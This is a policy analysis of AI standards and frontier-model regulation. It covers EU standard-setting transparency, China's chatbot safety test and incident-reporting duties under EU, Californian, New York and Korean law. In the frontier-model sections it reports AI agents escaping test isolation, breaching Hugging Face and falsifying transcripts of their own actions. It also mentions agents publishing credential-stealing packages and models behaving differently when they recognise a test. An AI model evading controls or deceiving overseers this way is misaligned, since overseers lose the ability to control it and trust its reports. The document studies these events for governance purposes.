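Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards, and that the public should know whom the experts work for. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have access to them.

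The Commission replied in February 2026 that a large role for industry is reasonable because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Commission has no official statistics, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industrial clients. The complainants had asked for consultants to name their clients.

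The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or it can write its own specifications instead, and the European Parliament and member states can object after citation. But under the Commission's checklist for reviewers, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting the law. No test for bias can do both, because choosing a measure of bias requires interpreting what the law means by discrimination.

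In response to the complaint, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the standards bodies make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones. Her further letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the request is not binding.

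If Europeans, who share a charter of rights, cannot agree on who should make these choices, governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's have even more reason to question who makes them. They would be adopting decisions made by people whose employers they cannot identify, in a committee where they have no vote.

### China's test for chatbots

In China, binding rules from 2023 require a company to assess the safety of a generative AI service and register it with the authorities if the service is open to the public and could shape public opinion. The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A sales listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes the standard as "recommended", so it is formally voluntary. But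 according to its introduction, it supports registration, testing and evaluation, so a company that doesn't follow it has to convince the registering officials by some other means. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published on the law site Conventus Law, likewise described a draft as supplying more specific and practical requirements for the 2023 rules.

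The English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation;
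- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- two failures of quality, inaccurate and unhelpful content, in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company then builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and checks the answers.

| Step | Figure in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
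| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each risk in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the others |
| Sampling | At least 1,000 random questions with people checking the answers, and at least 1,000 with software checking them |
| Pass rate | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500, a sample of at least 300, and at least 95% refused |
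| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500, a sample of at least 300, and no more than 5% refused |

A model can give up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 questions in a sample of 300 forbidden ones, and no more than 15 in a sample of 300 permitted ones. The company must refresh all the question banks at least once a month.

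Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The permitted questions, which the model has to answer, must cover subjects including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model's answers to politically risky questions must also be free of the listed risks.

Only the 90 per cent pass rate is a requirement in the main text. The other figures in the table come from an appendix marked "for reference". The contents page of CSET's translation shows that the question banks were in the main text of the 2024 document. The drafters may have moved the question banks to the appendix so that they could adjust the method without reopening the requirement.

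The standard has similar figures for training data. A company must reject a source if a random check finds illegal or harmful content in more than 5 per cent of it.

There is little public evidence of how well companies comply. They can run the tests themselves, and nobody publishes the results. CSET's introduction to the 2025 translation expresses doubt about how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

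The standard's preface names the organisations that drafted it, information that JTC 21 does not disclose about its own standards. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list has no consumer group or trade union.

### Which parts of a test are neutral

No other government seems to have adopted the Chinese test, but much of its procedure would work elsewhere. Brazil, for example, could delete the group on socialist values, add the forms of racism its law forbids, and write new lists of questions that a model should refuse and questions it should answer. It could keep the minimum number of questions per risk, the random sampling, the double check and the pairing of refusal tests. The test's contents would be much harder to adopt, because a democracy could not ask a model to avoid harming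 the national image without suppressing ordinary political criticism.

| Part of the test | Usable abroad? | The judgement inside it |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 1,000 | Yes | How much measurement error to accept |
| Paired refusal tests | Yes | Which questions belong on each side |
| The 90% pass rate | Only if the country agrees with it | How many bad answers to tolerate |
| The list of risks | In part | Which harms matter |
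| Checking the answers | Only with local judges | What counts as "discrimination" or "false information" |

The sampling is the closest to neutral, because its accuracy is the same in any country. With 1,000 random questions, a measured rate of 90 per cent is usually within about two points of the rate for the whole question bank. Even the parts of the list that look universal are not entirely so. The discrimination group, for example, has a catch-all entry but does not mention sexual orientation, which the EU's charter of rights does.

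Critics can reply that every number in such a test is a value judgement, and the arithmetic supports them. The minimums, 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. The company distributes the other 870 and can give more of them to subjects its model handles well. The pass rate also counts all 31 risks together, so a model that fails all 50 questions on each of four risks, but nothing else, scores 90 per cent. It could therefore promote terrorism in answer to every question on the subject and still pass. Scoring each risk separately or setting a higher pass rate for the worst risks would prevent this, but either change requires someone to rank the harms.

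This is a good argument against calling a detailed test neutral, but a weaker one against exporting it. The judgements are written as numbers and lists, so an importing country can see and change them, as many bank regulators did when they set capital ratios above the Basel minimum. A rule that only requires AI to be "safe" depends on the same judgements, but they are not written down. The danger is greater for a ministry with few specialists, which may copy the figure of 90 per cent because it looks scientific.

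The test also examines only what a chatbot says, and its list of risks has no separate entry for help with building weapons or for a model that evades human control. A government worried about those dangers would have to add them to the list, and a standard that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 would be far too lenient for instructions on making a pathogen.

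## Safety requirements for the most capable AI models

Since 2024 the EU, two American states and South Korea have passed laws for the developers of frontier models, those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Most of these laws address help with building weapons and loss of control, the two dangers that China's chatbot test leaves out. They require developers to assess severe risks, test models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues define loss of control as covering systems that people cannot reliably control, correct or shut down. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help make nerve gas than about what it may say on politics, so differences in values should be less of an obstacle to spreading these requirements than limited expertise and bargaining power.

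### From company promises to law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and what levels of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The companies could choose their own limits and ways of measuring risk, and a company that broke its promise would face only damage to its reputation.

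The EU made similar promises compulsory without making them much more precise. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The article sets no pass mark for the tests, and its deadline for reports is "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

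The Code of Practice, which the European Commission approved in 2025, contains the detailed requirements. Signatories must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and large-scale manipulation. The Code also calls for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. For example, testers might compare beginners who plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help to beginners who have only a search engine.

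The Code binds only its signatories. They can cite it to show that they comply with the Act, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. No such standard exists for these models. In 2026 EU lawmakers removed the Commission's power to make a code compulsory for the whole industry. Schwab and colleagues point out that the most detailed requirements they found for model developers are therefore voluntary.

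California put the Seoul idea into binding law in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the California Governor's Office (2026), the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also publish a report with each new model. METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous abilities, notes that these developers must report to the state every three months on the models they use internally. Each developer still writes its own framework, but the state can now fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework.

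California's SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It defined safety incidents based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version replaced this definition with California's, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

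CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across American states. The most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This helps explain why the duty to publish a framework spread quickly, since the companies had already promised to do it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* expects SB 53 to set a standard for the rest of the country and perhaps abroad. The prediction about the rest of the country has held in New York.

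South Korea's framework act and its enforcement decree took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. The act refers to subjects such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but does not name weapons or loss of control among the risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Californian law and the Korean decree now use the same figure.

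### One model under four laws

Legislators identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and developers know the number before anyone has tested the model. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

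| Law | Threshold | Further conditions | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate smaller models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Largely follows California | No |
| South Korea's act and decree | 10²⁶ | The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be | No |

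The model is at five times the European threshold and half of each of the other three. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and then meet all the duties in Article 55, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. In California, it has no duties under SB 53 for this model. According to the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal website, reporting incidents with models below the threshold is "encouraged, but not required".

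Governments could easily settle a tenfold difference, even though it sounds like a deep disagreement about risk, because they can see exactly what they disagree about. Schwab and colleagues make this point about definitions in general. Governments could agree on one number, but they have nothing definite to align when each government's rules cover whatever fits its own written description.

The thresholds also have the same weakness as the 90 per cent test for leases. A developer can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and stay outside three of the four laws. California reduces this problem by counting later training, so another 5 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would take the model over the threshold. Progress in training methods is harder to deal with. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a hypothetical rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today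 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. Only the EU law would then cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

South Korea's requirement that a model be state of the art does not go out of date in this way, because it compares models with one another. But a model has to meet all three Korean conditions, so the numerical threshold can still exclude a model that meets the other two. If the decree had required a model to meet only one of the conditions, the state-of-the-art requirement would have covered models that the ageing threshold missed.

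### Who had to report the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, which were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model and had acted in unexpected ways during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

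The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents in the test, which was meant to measure hacking ability, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own actions. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but it is much less clear whether any law required it to do so.

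| Law | Who had to report | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, probably | The AI Office, "without undue delay", or within five days under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody | If the act applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, because it applies only from 2027 | From then on, developers will have 72 hours to tell the state |
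| South Korea's act | Nobody | The act has no channel for reporting incidents |

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, because lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems such as medical devices and did not adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only "property" could plausibly cover the breach, and the word seems to mean physical objects here.

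The Commission tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, does the same, but neither document binds a court. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this reading of the Act is correct, because incident reports are meant to keep the regulator informed about systemic risk. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers the unreleased model, because the Act applies to models on the European market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way, and the institute thinks that model's involvement more naturally triggers the duty.

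SB 53 has four triggers. The first three are theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any of these harms from the Hugging Face breach.

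The fourth trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Falsified transcripts seem to fit this description, and the test was about hacking, not deception. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would have had to judge that itself. It is also unknown whether the unreleased model had passed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model.

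The European uncertainty has already had consequences. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. When a definition needs interpretation, the company that would have to report is the first to decide what it covers.

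California is now reconsidering its list. An executive order asks state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed making certain events reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is harmed. Examples are a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The institute prefers observable events because a developer cannot confidently judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

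But the proposal also includes a principle that would require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe matters to public safety or national security. State officials could add events to the list by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. The institute would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, because it expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to become more capable than today's best.

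### What the reporting duties miss

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Drawing on rules from public health, finance and nuclear safety, they designed an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They then applied it to ten cases, most of them real, and compared the difficulties they met with the wording of SB 53 and the EU Act. Under the procedure, five cases warranted international escalation, two warranted a lesser alert, and three were set aside.

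Gomez and colleagues first criticize both laws for mostly requiring reports only after harm occurs. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, the developer may see the conversation but will not see what the person does next. Police or doctors may see the result without knowing that a model was involved. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring governments to report even a single case immediately. In SB 53, only the deception trigger applies without confirmed harm. The gap is wider than Gomez and colleagues suggest, because they quote the definition from the act's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition for reports to the state covers stolen weights only if death or injury results.

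Both laws also treat incidents one at a time. SB 53 counts deaths in a single incident. If a model helped with thirty separate chemical attacks that each killed two people, 60 people would die, but no attack would come close to the threshold. In the EU, each death would count as a serious incident, but no rule would require anyone to connect them. Legislators can do better, since EU rules already require banks to group computer failures with the same cause and assess them together.

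The EU Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no measure they could apply to their own data. SB 53's two figures are easy to apply but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's banking rules, which use moderate figures such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

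Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report this as an incident would apply either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers track the rate and report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud. Companies would first have to agree on categories, as banks did under Basel II.

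The study reads the laws carefully but does not test how well they work in practice. The researchers chose the ten cases and built the procedure themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different conclusions. Still, the Hugging Face breach, which came three months after they posted the first version of the study, fell within the gap they had described.

Few countries have even these imperfect duties. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as requiring reports of AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed China and the EU in July 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The two papers differ on China, probably because they define an AI-specific duty differently.

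### Twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries and reported in August 2026 that such rules are common but seldom binding. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched for provisions on severe risks, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They kept 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions and recorded 205 cases in which a completed search had found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

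| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 (22%) |
| Binding documents that do not define the models they cover | 15 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions that use a compute threshold or official designation to decide which models are covered | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 of 136 |
| Incident-reporting provisions with both a deadline and a penalty | 3 of 27 |
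| Jurisdictions with no incident-reporting duty of their own | 10 of 20 |

The study says in one place that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but elsewhere it names Article 30 of the Korean act as a second binding evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model. South Korea is a partial or full exception, depending on how one reads that article. The broader finding holds either way, since the other 18 countries have no such duty.

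The provisions also give developers little guidance. They mention safety testing 21 times, but mostly without a benchmark or a definition of failure. Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Only four provisions call for checking that people can stop or override a system, three of them in the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India.

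Governments have taken different approaches to preventing loss of control over AI. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system immediately. India calls for a person to approve critical actions, and the EU's Code requires developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A developer could follow any one of these and neglect the other three. No two share a threshold, so regulators could not easily accept one another's findings.

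The researchers took their definitions and their four subjects partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to look the most complete. They acknowledge this, and tried to reduce the effect by setting a lower bar than the Act's for what counts as a systemic risk. They chose the countries deliberately rather than at random, left out military uses, and did not cover the United States or China. AI tools helped extract 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

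A more important limit is that the study records what documents require, not what happens in practice. Japan has no binding provisions in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the United Arab Emirates risk losing their licences if they ignore the central bank's guidance. Counting only binding law therefore understates the pressure on companies in some countries. However, the companies under this pressure are mostly banks and government suppliers, and few of them train frontier models.

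### Starting with principles

The core of Schuett and colleagues' argument is that governments perhaps should not write a test for loss of control into law if nobody yet knows what a good one looks like. They recommend that regulators first require developers to follow high-level principles, use outside experts to help them closely monitor how developers do so, and urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements should become more detailed as practice matures, though they allow that some could be detailed from the start.

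Schuett and colleagues base their argument on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. Regulators, in their view, have little expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. If these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a more detailed approach might be better.

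For the EU or Britain, most of the assumptions still seem reasonable. The Hugging Face breach surprised the company that ran the test, which is good evidence that the risks are poorly understood. California's experience also fits the sequence. The state began with a duty to write a framework and a loosely worded trigger for deception, and after one serious incident it is considering a more exact list of events. The assumption of close supervision is weaker. M. V. Iradukunda expects the Code to become a worldwide minimum but thinks the AI Office has too few resources for its task, which could leave developers to lead the Code's implementation.

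Supervision is a much bigger problem for a country with few experts. Suppose a ministry with three AI specialists adopts the principle that frontier models must be safe. A developer sends it a 200-page report arguing that the risk of losing control of its new model is acceptably low. To judge this, the specialists need to know which tests the developer left out and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. They would also need access to the model, which a foreign developer has little reason to give them. The assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules fails here because the ministry can't do either.

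By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, such a country should want more detailed rules. But the reasons against writing detailed tests today apply everywhere. A ministry that copied a foreign test protocol would get an immature method and have no one to tell it when the method became obsolete. This problem has already occurred in African countries that copied Europe's notification duties on data processing and kept them after Europe dropped them.

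Whether principles or detailed rules work better probably depends on the requirement, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. Even a small country can write detailed rules for reporting incidents from the start, because officials need little expertise to receive a report. The rules must specify which events to report, where and by when. India's cybersecurity agency has added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspicions involving AI-generated fakes through the channel they already use. Evaluating models takes experts every time, so a small country would do better to rely on tests by others, as Christoph proposed for European safety reports.

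This kind of dependence has risks. The EU's testers may not check how a model behaves in Swahili, or whether it can help someone attack the kind of water system Kenya uses. The argument for starting with principles also depends on the developer answering the regulator's questions. Developers usually answer governments that can keep them out of a large market or arrest their executives.

### Whether importing countries can constrain developers

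Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that countries without frontier developers can constrain those developers at all. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument for this view. The EU AI Act, the most ambitious attempt, has faltered through repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. No international agreement can bind an American government that considers control over its own AI industry a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology rules spread when few politicians were paying attention, but many now pay attention to AI. Leicht concludes that such countries should govern how people use AI models on their territory, and that trying to constrain developers through domestic law is now counterproductive.

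A good deal of evidence supports Leicht. Most of the 20 jurisdictions have already done what he recommends, mainly through financial supervisors, courts, election authorities and government purchasing, which have power over organisations within their reach. Industry in Chile at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation that companies disclose their use of chatbots, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Canada's voluntary code for developers has had less effect. An expert the researchers interviewed said it carries little weight because the main frontier developers have not signed it.

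The EU is a weaker example for his case than he acknowledges. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But these companies do not want to lose the EU market, so the EU's experience is weak evidence of what Peru or Kenya could achieve alone.

The larger difficulty is that rules on the use of AI cannot address the dangers that frontier laws are meant to address. The Hugging Face agents attacked after breaking out of a test inside the developer's own systems, not because a customer had misused them, and one of the models was not on sale anywhere. A rule on how banks or hospitals in Nairobi use AI would have made no difference. Australia, which hosts no frontier developer, had a government health portal breached in June, but no binding Australian law requires the developer to report such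 an incident to the country's authorities.

Governments can achieve part of this through their purchasing. Japan's 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to supply evidence of testing and to check the system again after a major model update. Leicht distinguishes such conditions, which apply equally to foreign and domestic suppliers, from conditions that favour local companies, which he considers the first step towards protectionism. A developer can refuse to sell to one ministry, but it would lose much more business by refusing if the governments of several sizeable economies asked for the same evidence. Those governments would also find it easier to agree on a list of evidence than on a definition of safety.

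African governments could also work through the EU's AI Office, the one regulator that does have power over developers. Iradukunda suggests that they keep their own databases of AI incidents, using the harm categories in the EU's Code, and share them with the office. The office can demand information from a developer, test the model itself and order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Kenya could therefore report a problem to a regulator able to act on it, without needing a large market or a team of testers. But officials in Brussels would still decide whether harm in Kenya was worth pursuing, and the Act does not require them to pursue it.
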